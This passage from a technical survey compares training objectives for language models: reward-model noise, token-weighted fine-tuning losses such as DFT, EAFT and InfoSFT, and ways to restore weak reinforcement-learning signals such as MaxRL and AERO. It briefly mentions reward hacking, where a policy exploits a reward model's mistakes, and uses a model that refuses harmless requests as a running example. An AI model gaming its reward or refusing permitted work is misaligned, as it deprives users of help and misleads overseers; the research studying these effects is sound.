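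The type of noise also matters. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences with clean and corrupted labels. Systematic shifts in the grades left RewardBench accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on clean data. Random labels reduced accuracy gradually, to 53.2% when every label was random.

Overconfidence can be a problem even when the labels are correct, because Bradley-Terry margins have no finite optimum on pairs the model can order. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL term that gives the preference probability an optimum below 1. The model can still reward the wrong features, so a finite optimum is not enough to rule out over-optimisation, although the paper presents it as a guarantee. Label smoothing also has a finite optimum, and it lowered the average score with both of Xie and colleagues'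 base models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) instead changes the reward model, building each score from a sparse set of non-negative factors. This reduced the correlation between reward and answer length on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 0.488 to 0.123.

However, a bounded score can cause learning to stop too early. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to give each answer a probability distribution over ratings. Suppose the ratings run from 1 to 9, a good answer must get 7 to 9, and a bad one must get 1 to 3. Any rating in the good range already beats every rating in the bad range, so moving the good answer from 7 to 9 doesn't improve the objective. The gradient is the same for all three good ratings, so learning within the range stagnates. The paper addresses this by changing which combinations of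 ratings are permitted, so that higher ratings for good answers and lower ones for bad answers still improve the objective. Together with the quality labels it requires, this change raised the average on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes, but RewardBench accuracy fell at every size, by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

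## Supervised fine-tuning experiments: giving unlikely tokens less weight

NormBT adds weight where a reward model's gradients are weak, whereas most recent proposals for SFT reduce the weight of the tokens with the strongest gradients. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on a reference token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the least likely tokens get the strongest gradients. Some of these tokens carry knowledge the model lacks, such as the name of an unfamiliar drug. Others are mistakes in the data, choices among equally good wordings, or parts of statements that conflict with something the model has right. All of them can have the same low probability, such as 0.01, and researchers disagree about how far to trust them.

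### A loss with adjustable emphasis

*Beyond Log Likelihood* compares losses from the family

(1 − p^α) / α

where p is the probability of the reference token. As α approaches 0, this becomes −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as −p. The slope of the loss with respect to p is −p^(α−1), and the slope of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p), so the push on that logit is

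p^α × (1 − p)

This is largest at p = α/(1 + α).

| Loss | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 | Push is largest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, α → 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | p near 0 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.01 | p = 0.09 |
| −p, α = 1 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 | p = 0.5 |
| α = 10 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0005 | 0.009 | p = 0.91 |

The row for −p gives the expected-reward gradient from the two-answer example. If a model samples one token and receives a reward of 1 for matching the reference, its expected reward is p, so lowering the loss −p is the same as raising the expected reward. Training on −p therefore starts slowly when the reference token is unlikely, as RL does with rare behaviour, even though the dataset supplies the answer.

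The experiments use AdamW, a version of Adam that rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so changing the loss matters mainly because it changes how much each token counts relative to the others. With cross-entropy, a token at p = 0.01 gets a gradient about twice as large as a token at p = 0.5, while with −p its gradient is about one twenty-fifth as large.

### Strong and weak starting points

The paper tests these losses on 8 models and 27 benchmarks. Its main claim is that the best loss depends on how well the base model already predicts the training data. It calls this range of ability the model-capability continuum, and measures a model's place on it by the average probability the base model gives to the reference tokens. The table shows some of the results as average accuracy in per cent.

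| Base model and task | Average p before training | Accuracy before training | Cross-entropy | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.80 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.80 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | 0.07 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

In mathematics, a simpler change worked almost as well as using −p as the loss. Keeping cross-entropy but skipping every token with p below 0.2 raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score to 32.0, so the gain doesn't depend on the exact shape of the loss function.

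It is harder to explain why accuracy was highest when the model trained on only the most likely tenth of the tokens. More than 80% of the tokens in this dataset started with p above 0.55, so the top tenth must have started with p close to 1. That left almost no error to correct and seemingly little for the model to learn about mathematics.

In medicine, −p and cross-entropy have similar average scores but differ more on individual benchmarks. On both Llama models, −p scored more than 12 points higher than cross-entropy on the medical part of GPQA and about 10 points lower on one version of MedBullets, a set of clinical questions. Models seem to learn somewhat different things from the two losses.

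In the puzzles, the model must read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Training on −p lowered Qwen2.5-7B's text-similarity score from 45 to 10, while cross-entropy raised it to 82. But only one of the four models solved more than 2% of the puzzles with either loss. In a more practical test on seven languages with little training text, including Nepali and Yoruba, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 16.1% with cross-entropy and 11.5% with −p.

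The paper also proves that the ranking of the two losses reverses between strong and weak models, but the proof for weak models is of limited use because it assumes that they give every token the same probability. Under that assumption, the gradient of −p is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a small constant, which a higher learning rate would cancel. On real puzzles, the problem is more likely to be that −p gives more weight to tokens the model already predicts.

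The evidence on model size is confounded by differences in learning rate and batch size. In general instruction tuning, the −p model won 41% of comparisons against the cross-entropy model at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 58% at 14 billion. The paper says that only the size of the base model changed, but its appendix lists a different learning rate and batch size for each size, with the learning rate falling from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

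The reliability of the labels may matter as much as the model's capability. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 82% before fine-tuning. Training with cross-entropy raised this to 95.0%, and training with −p raised it to 93.4%. When the researchers corrupted some of the training labels, cross-entropy gave 27.0% and −p gave 91.6%. The paper places the clean version at the weak end of its continuum and the noisy version at the strong end, although the model and the questions are the same. Cross-entropy's fall to roughly the level of guessing suggests systematic errors or unstable training, because with a small share of random wrong labels the average target still favours the right answer.

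### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues derived the gradient of the −p loss differently. They interpret SFT as RL with an implicit 1/p weight. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels that weight by multiplying each token's loss by p and treating this factor as a constant, which changes one line of code. The push on the reference token's logit becomes p(1 − p).

The rationale is weak because the cross-entropy gradient was never excessively large. One of their own experiments also counts against it. According to the derivation, each answer should be weighted by the probability of the whole answer. With this weighting, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, slightly below its 15.9% before fine-tuning. Weighting each token by its own probability gave 31.6%. Whole-answer weighting had little chance of working because the probability of a long answer is so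 small, but the token-level weighting that worked doesn't follow from the derivation.

The measured gains are nevertheless large. Ordinary SFT raised the same model only to 18.0%. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. DFT also outperformed SFT at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried, and when they trained only small added matrices instead of the full model.

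DFT failed on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but DFT lowered it to 30.1%. When a model hasn't learned a fact, it assigns low probability p to the tokens that express it, so DFT barely trains on them.

SFT raised the probabilities of the least likely tokens the most. DFT instead pushed token probabilities towards both extremes, and the tokens with the lowest probabilities were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. This fits *ProFit*, in which Liu and colleagues found that most low-probability tokens in reference answers are interchangeable.

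### Better reasoning or less random sampling

Part of DFT's advantage comes from the way the benchmarks sample answers. Recall the dataset in which 60% of answers begin with "Yes" and 40% with "Certainly". Cross-entropy stops pushing when the model matches those proportions. If p is the probability of "Yes", the average −p loss is

−[0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)]

and the push on z, the logit of "Yes" minus that of "Certainly", is 0.2 × p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is 0.048, and it stays positive until p reaches 1. Training on −p therefore drives the model towards always giving the commonest answer, which makes its output less random.

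Wu and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A model with less random output makes fewer mistakes at this setting, even if its best answer is no better. In *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 examples from the same dataset, at the same learning rate, and tested it on the MATH-500 problems.

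| Decoding | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, Wu and colleagues | 43.8 | 64.9 |
| Greedy, Sabbaghi and colleagues | 61.6 | 59.2 |

SFT scores about 18 points higher without the randomness, while DFT scores no higher. Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that the entropy of the DFT model's output fell almost to zero. With eight attempts per problem, the SFT model solved 81.1% of the problems at least once, compared with 77.0% for the DFT model and 77.5% for the untrained model.

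Randomness doesn't explain all of the difference between DFT and SFT, because on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model DFT scored higher even with greedy decoding, 65.4% to 53.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, DFT scored lower, 15.5% to 24.0%. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found smaller differences with the same training dataset. DFT led SFT on MATH by 3.7 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 0.5 points with an instruction-tuned DeepSeekMath model.

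The same effect may account for two other results. Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its own correct answers, and it averaged 24.0% with cross-entropy and 35.4% with DFT. These answers contain no other writer's style or outside knowledge for DFT to ignore, so the simplest explanation for the gap is that DFT makes the model's output less random. Less random output could also explain why training on the most likely tenth of tokens worked so well in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, which also sampled its mathematics answers at temperature 1.0.

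### Confident conflicts

A reference token can have a low p because the model is unsure or because it confidently prefers another token. Entropy distinguishes the two cases, since it is high in the first and low in the second. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call a low-probability reference token at a low-entropy position a "confident conflict". In their example, the model expects "ball" where the training answer has "truncated icosahedron".

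They are concerned with forgetting, in which training on one subject makes a model worse at others. In a first experiment, they ignored every token in the lowest 15% on both probability and entropy, and forgetting almost disappeared. They compared this run with ordinary SFT, not with a run that ignored the same number of other unlikely tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the role of entropy.

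Their full method, EAFT, keeps every token but multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by log 20 so that the weight runs from 0 to 1. They trained three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 mathematics answers written by a much larger Qwen model and checked for correctness. The table shows average mathematics accuracy and the change in points on three general benchmarks.

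| Model | Maths before | Maths: SFT / DFT / EAFT | General change: SFT / DFT / EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 | 69.4 / 63.5 / 69.3 | −4.6 / −3.0 / −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 | 66.5 / 55.3 / 65.5 | −3.2 / −4.1 / −1.1 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 | 40.1 / 36.4 / 39.4 | −6.0 / −8.4 / −3.9 |

EAFT keeps nearly all of the gain in mathematics and causes the least forgetting. For Qwen3-4B, most of the forgetting after SFT comes from one benchmark, a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to, where accuracy fell from 85.2% to 74.5%. (The paper gives an average of 76.5 after SFT, but the three printed scores average 76.8, which would make the drop 4.3 points.) EAFT also reduced forgetting after training on medical reasoning, from 4.8 points to 1.6, and after training on the use of software tools, from 6.3 to 3.6.

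### Gradient length doesn't explain the forgetting

Diao and colleagues explain their results by saying that cross-entropy produces a very large gradient when the model is confident and wrong, and a smaller one when it is uncertain. At equal p, this is almost entirely untrue, because entropy can change the length of the logit gradient by at most a factor of √2.

If a reference token has p = 0.01 and one other token has the remaining 0.99, the gradient has length 1.40. If 19 other tokens share the 0.99 equally, the length is 1.02. EAFT's weights for the two cases are 0.019 and 0.99, so the method corrects a difference of less than 40% with weights that differ by a factor of about 50. The next table gives the push on the reference token's logit for these two cases and two others.

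| Position | Cross-entropy | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, one rival (confident conflict) | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.019 |
| p = 0.01, 19 equal rivals | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| p = 0.5, one rival | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| p = 0.9, one rival | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.011 |

Diao and colleagues write that methods based on probability alone risk amplifying the harmful gradients, but DFT shrinks the gradient on a confident conflict even more than EAFT does. If large gradients on these tokens caused the forgetting, DFT should prevent it about as well as EAFT does. Instead, all three models forgot more with DFT than with EAFT, and two of them forgot more than with ordinary SFT.

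The last row suggests that some of the forgetting under DFT may come from making already likely tokens even more likely. DFT keeps training on tokens the model already predicts well, and AdamW's rescaling makes them a larger part of each step. EAFT leaves almost every confident position alone, whether the model is right or wrong.

The direction of the gradient could also matter. With one rival, the update lowers that token's logit in proportion to 0.99, whereas with 19 rivals it lowers each logit in proportion to 0.05. A token that the model predicts with near certainty in one place is probably correct in many similar places, and because the weights are shared, the update would make it less likely there too. Long training may add to this effect. The runs lasted up to ten passes through the data, and SFT drove the loss on low-entropy tokens towards zero, while EAFT left it roughly steady.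 No experiment has tested these explanations directly yet. Multiplying the gradient of every confident conflict by 1/√2 would remove the difference in gradient norm, but it probably would not stop the forgetting.

Researchers also disagree about whether to suppress these tokens at all. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, regard a confident miss as a critical error, such as the wrong final digit of a sum, and an uncertain miss as a matter of wording. Their method weights the reference token by comparing its rank among the model's predictions with the average rank under the model's distribution. The weight is about 1.29 for the confident conflict in the table, and about 1.04 with 19 equal rivals if the reference token ranks last. EAFT gives the second case more weight than the first.

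Yu and colleagues also inserted noise tokens into training answers and measured how many of them each method would place in the most heavily weighted tenth of tokens. Weighting by entropy placed 55% of the noise there, and their own method placed 26%. Chance would place 10% there, so neither method reliably identifies noise.

Whether to give conflicting tokens less weight depends on what they are. In the data of Diao and colleagues, they included personal names, rare terms and errors, which a model can ignore with little harm. But a developer who wants to correct an outdated fact or reverse a habit needs the model to learn from such conflicts, and Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT would hinder this training. For the model that refuses a harmless request 9,999 times in 10,000, if the helpful answer depends on one token with one rival, the initial push towards that token is 0.9999 under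 cross-entropy, 0.0001 under DFT and about 0.0003 under EAFT. DFT and EAFT therefore give up SFT's main advantage over RL for this kind of change.

### Why results for DFT disagree

Wu and colleagues found that DFT beat SFT by more than 13 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Diao and colleagues found that it did worse than SFT on mathematics with all three models they tested. The two comparisons differ in almost every respect.

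The most important difference is probably the starting model. Wu and colleagues used base models, which had not learned to answer questions reliably, and sampled at temperature 1.0. Such models have a lot to gain from less random output. Qwen3-4B was already instruction-tuned and scored 68.3% before the experiment.

Wu and colleagues also used different data. They trained for one pass on solutions collected from many sources, which probably contain more noise than the checked answers in the EAFT experiments. Ignoring unlikely tokens does more harm when those tokens are usually right. This fits the result for Qwen2.5-32B, which had a good deal to learn from the larger model's answers. SFT raised its mathematics average by 22.7 points, about twice the gain from DFT.

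The size of the differences is also somewhat uncertain. Two of the three mathematics benchmarks in the EAFT comparison are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. On Qwen3-4B, DFT's deficit on these two benchmarks is about five problems out of 60. Diao and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the evaluation benchmarks themselves.

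Data quality alone doesn't determine whether DFT beats SFT, since two experiments with long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 got opposite results. Wu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and got 38.2% with DFT and 29.2% with SFT. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its accuracy on AMC competition problems rose from 43.7% to 52.4% with SFT but fell to 38.1% with DFT. The traces begin with a special marker and follow a format that this model almost never produces, so DFT hardly trained on it. The limit on answer length may also have played a part. Sabbaghi and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens. If Wu and colleagues kept their usual limit of 4,096, it would have cut off answers from a model that had learned to reason at length.

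### More weight in the middle

InfoSFT, the method of Sabbaghi and colleagues, is a compromise between SFT and DFT. Its derivation treats the reference answer as one sample from an expert who might have answered in other ways. It then asks which update brings the model closest to the expert's whole distribution for a limited amount of change. If the expert would give the observed answer with probability c, the best update moves the model's probability from p to c and no further. This leads to the token weight

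p × [log(c/(1 − c)) − log(p/(1 − p))]

with a minimum of zero. Since c is unknown, the method uses 0.93 for every token, a figure based on how confident models are in their own correct answers. Tokens above that probability get no update.

With this weight, the push is 0.071 at p = 0.01, 0.65 at p = 0.5 and 0.035 at p = 0.9. A token at p = 0.01 gets about 11% of the push of a token at p = 0.5, compared with 4% under DFT. Using one constant for c makes the theory much less appealing, because a word the expert would use one time in twenty gets the same target as a word the expert would always use.

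Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 66.2% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding after training with InfoSFT, higher than with SFT or DFT. InfoSFT also led on the two larger models, and entropy did not collapse as it did with DFT. When Sabbaghi and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model on science questions and tool use at several learning rates, InfoSFT gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities.

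InfoSFT did worse than SFT on the reasoning traces, scoring 47.5% on AMC problems. One pass of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT scored 50.9%, which was also below two passes of SFT. The combination did best on AIME with eight attempts per problem, solving 50.0% against 43.3%, a difference of two problems. This order of training makes sense given the gradients, because cross-entropy first makes the unfamiliar format likely, and InfoSFT can train on it once its tokens have reached moderate probabilities.

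### What a token weight can't do

All the token weights so far change how strongly the model imitates the reference token and leave the alternatives to the model itself. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, make this explicit by working backwards from the gradient. Since the cross-entropy gradient is prediction minus target, any token loss has an implied target, which is the prediction minus the logit gradient. For a weight w between 0 and 1, the implied target is

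w × reference token + (1 − w) × the model's own prediction

With DFT at p = 0.01, this target gives the reference token a probability of only about 0.02. The training signal weakens in the same way whether the label is noise or the model lacks the knowledge. Xie and colleagues replace the model's prediction in the second term with a mixture that includes a teacher model's predictions, so an unlikely token still gets a strong training signal if the teacher gives it a high probability. Their method did best in the ten model-dataset combinations they tested, but it needs a suitable teacher.

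Li and colleagues describe another limit in their September 2026 paper on token reweighting, which separates uncertain predictions from confident disagreement. A weight that is never negative can shrink or enlarge the update towards a reference token but can't reverse its direction. If SFT has already taught the model something harmful, a smaller weight slows further learning but doesn't undo what the model has learned. They note that this limit applies to one token's own gradient and doesn't prove that undoing the harm is impossible, because updates from other tokens change the same model parameters and can reverse what was learned.

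Their alternative, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT on a set of small added matrices and then freezes all the weights. A second stage learns a multiplier for each matrix at each token. A multiplier of 1 keeps the learned change, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. SCALE averaged 37.8% on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 5.0 points more than DFT. Its lead was 6.1 points with the 7-billion-parameter version and 1.9 points with Qwen3-4B-Base.

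These gains may not come from reversing harmful features. The second stage uses no reference token in its loss and trains the multipliers only to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. The scores are averages over 16 answers per problem, and the DFT results showed that such averages can rise when output becomes less random. Lowering entropy helps only where the model already favours the right answer, which Li and colleagues state as a condition of their analysis. In the two-answer example, lowering entropy pushes z by z × p(1 − p), which is −0.045 at p = 0.01, so the good answer becomes even rarer.

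## Reinforcement-learning experiments: restoring a missing or clipped signal

SFT always has a reference token whose probability it can raise, so researchers could weaken the signal on unlikely tokens and still have something to train on. In RL, the signal is often missing already. When all of a model's answers to a prompt earn about the same reward, the expected gradient nearly vanishes, and ratio clipping or a badly placed KL penalty can remove or distort what remains. Several groups have tried to restore the signal. Some of their experiments change only the size of each update, while others change so much at once that it is hard to attribute the results to any single change.

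### Prompts that RL could not improve

In 2023, Razin and colleagues compared RL with SFT on seven datasets from the GRUE benchmark, using PPO as the RL algorithm and models that are tiny by current standards. To measure each prompt's reward spread before training, they sampled ten answers to each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | Reward before | After RL | After SFT | Correlation, RL | Correlation, SFT |
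|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The rewards are averages over the training prompts. The last two columns give the correlation, across prompts, between the initial reward spread and the size of the change in average reward.

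In three of the seven datasets (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen), many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, RL left the average reward at about 0.1, while SFT more than quadrupled it. On ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table, RL reached only a third of SFT's reward. RL did better than SFT on three of the other four datasets.

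The correlations mostly agree. On NarrativeQA, prompts with more spread changed more under RL, whereas spread hardly mattered under SFT. On IMDB, the two correlations are equal because most prompts with little spread already had high rewards, so neither method had much to change. The CommonGen result is less convincing because the correlation under RL is only 0.18.

SFT has a built-in advantage on six of the datasets, where the reward measures overlap with a reference text and SFT trains directly on that text. But RL won on two of those six, so this advantage alone can't explain why RL failed on only some datasets.

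Poor exploration is a more serious alternative. A language model can give so many different answers that a handful of samples may miss the good ones. The estimated gradient would then be poor even if the true one were large.

### A test without sampling luck

To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built tasks with so few possible answers that a program could compute the expected gradient exactly. They used a small network on handwritten digits, a larger one on photographs and a small BERT language model on pairs of sentences. In the first phase, each image had five correct labels and each sentence pair had three, most of them random. The networks learned to spread their probability roughly evenly over these labels. In the second phase, only one label was correct. It earned a reward of 1, and every other label earned −1.

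For 90% of the examples, the correct label in the second phase was one of the earlier labels, so the network already gave it a probability of about a fifth or a third. For the remaining 10%, it was a label the network had learned to avoid. These examples started with rewards close to −1, with almost no spread.

RL had no difficulty with the 90%, but it failed to reach a high reward on the 10% in a reasonable time, even though the runs lasted 5,000 passes through the data. SFT quickly learned both. Using plain gradient descent instead of Adam made RL's difficulty worse. The gradient was exact at every step, so unlucky samples can't explain RL's difficulty. Both methods used the same networks and examples, which makes this a much better test of the training objective than the comparison on GRUE.

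In a variant of the experiment, the low-spread examples started with an average reward of 0.5 instead of −1, so they fell short of a perfect reward by 0.5 instead of 2. RL still couldn't maximise the reward, which showed that whether it could learn depended on the spread rather than the size of the error.

The random labels probably make RL look worse than it would in practice, because learning the label of one image does little to help a network with others. A language model, by contrast, can use what it learns on easy prompts to make progress on harder ones.

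### Larger steps and more randomness

Razin and colleagues tried to compensate for small gradients on NarrativeQA by taking larger steps. They also tried two common ways to make a policy explore more: raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, and adding an entropy bonus to the objective.

| Change to RL on NarrativeQA | Final training reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.101 |
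| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| SFT before RL | 0.537 |

All nine attempts ended below the default settings. A higher learning rate, like Adam's rescaling, doesn't change the balance between prompts, and it may make the steps from prompts with more spread too large. Temperature and entropy bonuses can produce a nonzero gradient, but bad answers vastly outnumber good ones, so spreading probability over all answers does little to help the model find the good ones.

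SFT before RL worked because it made good answers likely enough to sample. Full SFT without RL had already reached a reward of 0.493 on this dataset, so most of the 0.537 came from imitation. But after SFT on only 1% of the labelled inputs, for 40% of the usual steps, RL still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. This was about 0.52, slightly more than full SFT reached alone. The short SFT phase also greatly reduced the number of prompts with little spread in reward.

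This supports the view that SFT's role here is to start the signal, although SFT on even 1% of the inputs can also teach a model something else useful, such as answering the question instead of continuing the passage. Razin and colleagues also calculate that RL adds 5 to 18 times more reward after SFT. That ratio is hard to interpret because RL alone added no measurable reward on NarrativeQA.

### Accurate rewards that lie too close together

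In RLHF, the spread also depends on the reward model. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy is enough.

Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of quality, so they could score any answer without human judges. The policy was Pythia-2.8B after SFT. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, ranging from only pairs of the policy's own answers to only pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores while keeping its ranking of every pair. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing their variance, which is the square of the reward spread.

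| Reward model | Variance on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

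They trained the policy with each reward for six passes through the prompts, using RLOO and three runs per reward. Training on the compressed reward, which ranks every pair correctly, raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes, even training on the true reward raised it more slowly than training on one of the imperfect models.

After one pass, the variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of pairs, had a correlation of −0.40 with the gain in true reward. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain in true reward, at 0.94.

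These correlations come from very few reward models, and the negative one depends heavily on the deliberately compressed reward, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. The five trained models can't separate the effects of variance and accuracy, because the ones with more variance were also more accurate on the policy's own answers. The compressed reward is better evidence because it keeps the ranking correct while reducing the differences in reward that drive the update.

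Compression should matter less under GRPO than under RLOO, because GRPO's advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards.

The reward model's accuracy matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could eventually fall, because the policy was learning to exploit the model's mistakes. A second experiment used four public reward models with policies from the Pythia and Llama families. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, gave the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but those gains did not carry over to the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies, which makes sense because the variance depends on the answers a policy is likely to give.

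The largest reward model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, but the policies had at most about 3 billion. The slow start may be less of a problem for a stronger policy whose answers vary more in quality.

### Dividing by the success rate

The success rate fixes the spread of a verifiable reward, so no choice of reward model can increase it. The remaining option is to change each prompt's weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes doing this with MaxRL, a one-line change that divides each advantage by the group's average reward, rather than by the standard deviation as GRPO does.

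If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage becomes 7 and each wrong answer gets −1. The update for a prompt is then the sample estimate of the Gradient Gap multiplied by the share of wrong answers in the group.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO multiplier | MaxRL multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

In every row except the top one, where the group has no correct answers, this is the 1 − p of cross-entropy with p replaced by the group's success rate.

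The researchers first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, where they could also train with cross-entropy. Ordinary policy gradient made no real progress from the low initial success rate, even with many sampled labels per image. MaxRL learned from the same kind of samples, and with enough of them its progress closely followed that of cross-entropy. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the weight on hard examples causes the difference, because the researchers could compare MaxRL with the exact objective it approximates.

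They then trained a 3-million-parameter model to find paths through mazes, with a million different mazes so that it never had to repeat one. MaxRL with 4 answers per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, MaxRL at first improved more slowly than RLOO and GRPO. A method that gives less weight to nearly solved problems takes longer to solve them fully. When a 360-million-parameter model trained on the same problems for up to 50 passes, RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, with MaxRL still behind, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30.

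The largest runs used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics prompts and 16 answers per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets. The advertised gain of "up to 20×" refers to sampling after training. The MaxRL model needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO model to have the same chance of producing at least one correct answer. This saves computation only if a reliable checker can pick out the correct answer, as it can for formal proofs and some programs. The accuracy of a single answer was similar or better, but any gain was much smaller than the reduction in samples.

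Models trained with GRPO were often less likely than the untrained model to find a correct answer in a large number of attempts. MaxRL did better than both in seven of eight comparisons. Its greater weight on hard prompts plausibly explains the improvement, since it rewards a model for solving new problems instead of repeating its successes.

All of these runs took only one step on each batch of answers, so clipping had no effect and the methods differed only in how they computed advantages. Changing that computation alters both the overall step size and the weighting of prompts, but an optimiser such as Adam cancels most of the change in overall size. MaxRL therefore tests the weighting of prompts fairly directly.

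### When every answer fails

Like GRPO, MaxRL makes no update when every sampled answer is wrong. At a success rate of 0.1%, that happens in 98.4% of groups of 16 answers. The researchers avoided this in the maze experiment with a short supervised phase, which gave the model some initial success.

For the model that refuses a harmless request 9,999 times in 10,000, most of the signal is still missing under MaxRL. With 16 answers per group, the expected gradient in the two-answer version is about 0.0004 under GRPO and 0.0015 under MaxRL. The MaxRL gradient is nearly four times as large as GRPO's but more than 600 times smaller than SFT's.

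Zhang and colleagues found that more than 35% of prompts gave no signal in their GRPO runs on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Across checkpoints, the share of prompts the model never answered correctly correlated at −0.86 with test performance. A better model will fail on fewer prompts in any case, so this correlation doesn't show that the missing signal held the models back.

AERO first samples eight answers per prompt. If all eight are wrong, it samples two more at a time until one is correct or the budget runs out. This raised the proportion of prompts with at least one correct answer by 26%. If a prompt still has no correct answer, AERO uses (c + 1)/(n + 2) as the baseline instead of the observed success rate. Here c is the number of correct answers out of n. Eight wrong answers give a baseline of 0.1 instead of 0, so each gets a negative advantage.

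The second measure restores a gradient but adds little information. Penalising an answer the model is almost certain to give has little effect. In the two-answer example, with an advantage of −0.1 and a success rate of 1%, the push on z is only 0.001 before any further scaling. In a real model, the penalty also lowers the probability of the sampled wrong answers without favouring a correct one. The extra sampling is more promising because it can find an answer worth reinforcing.

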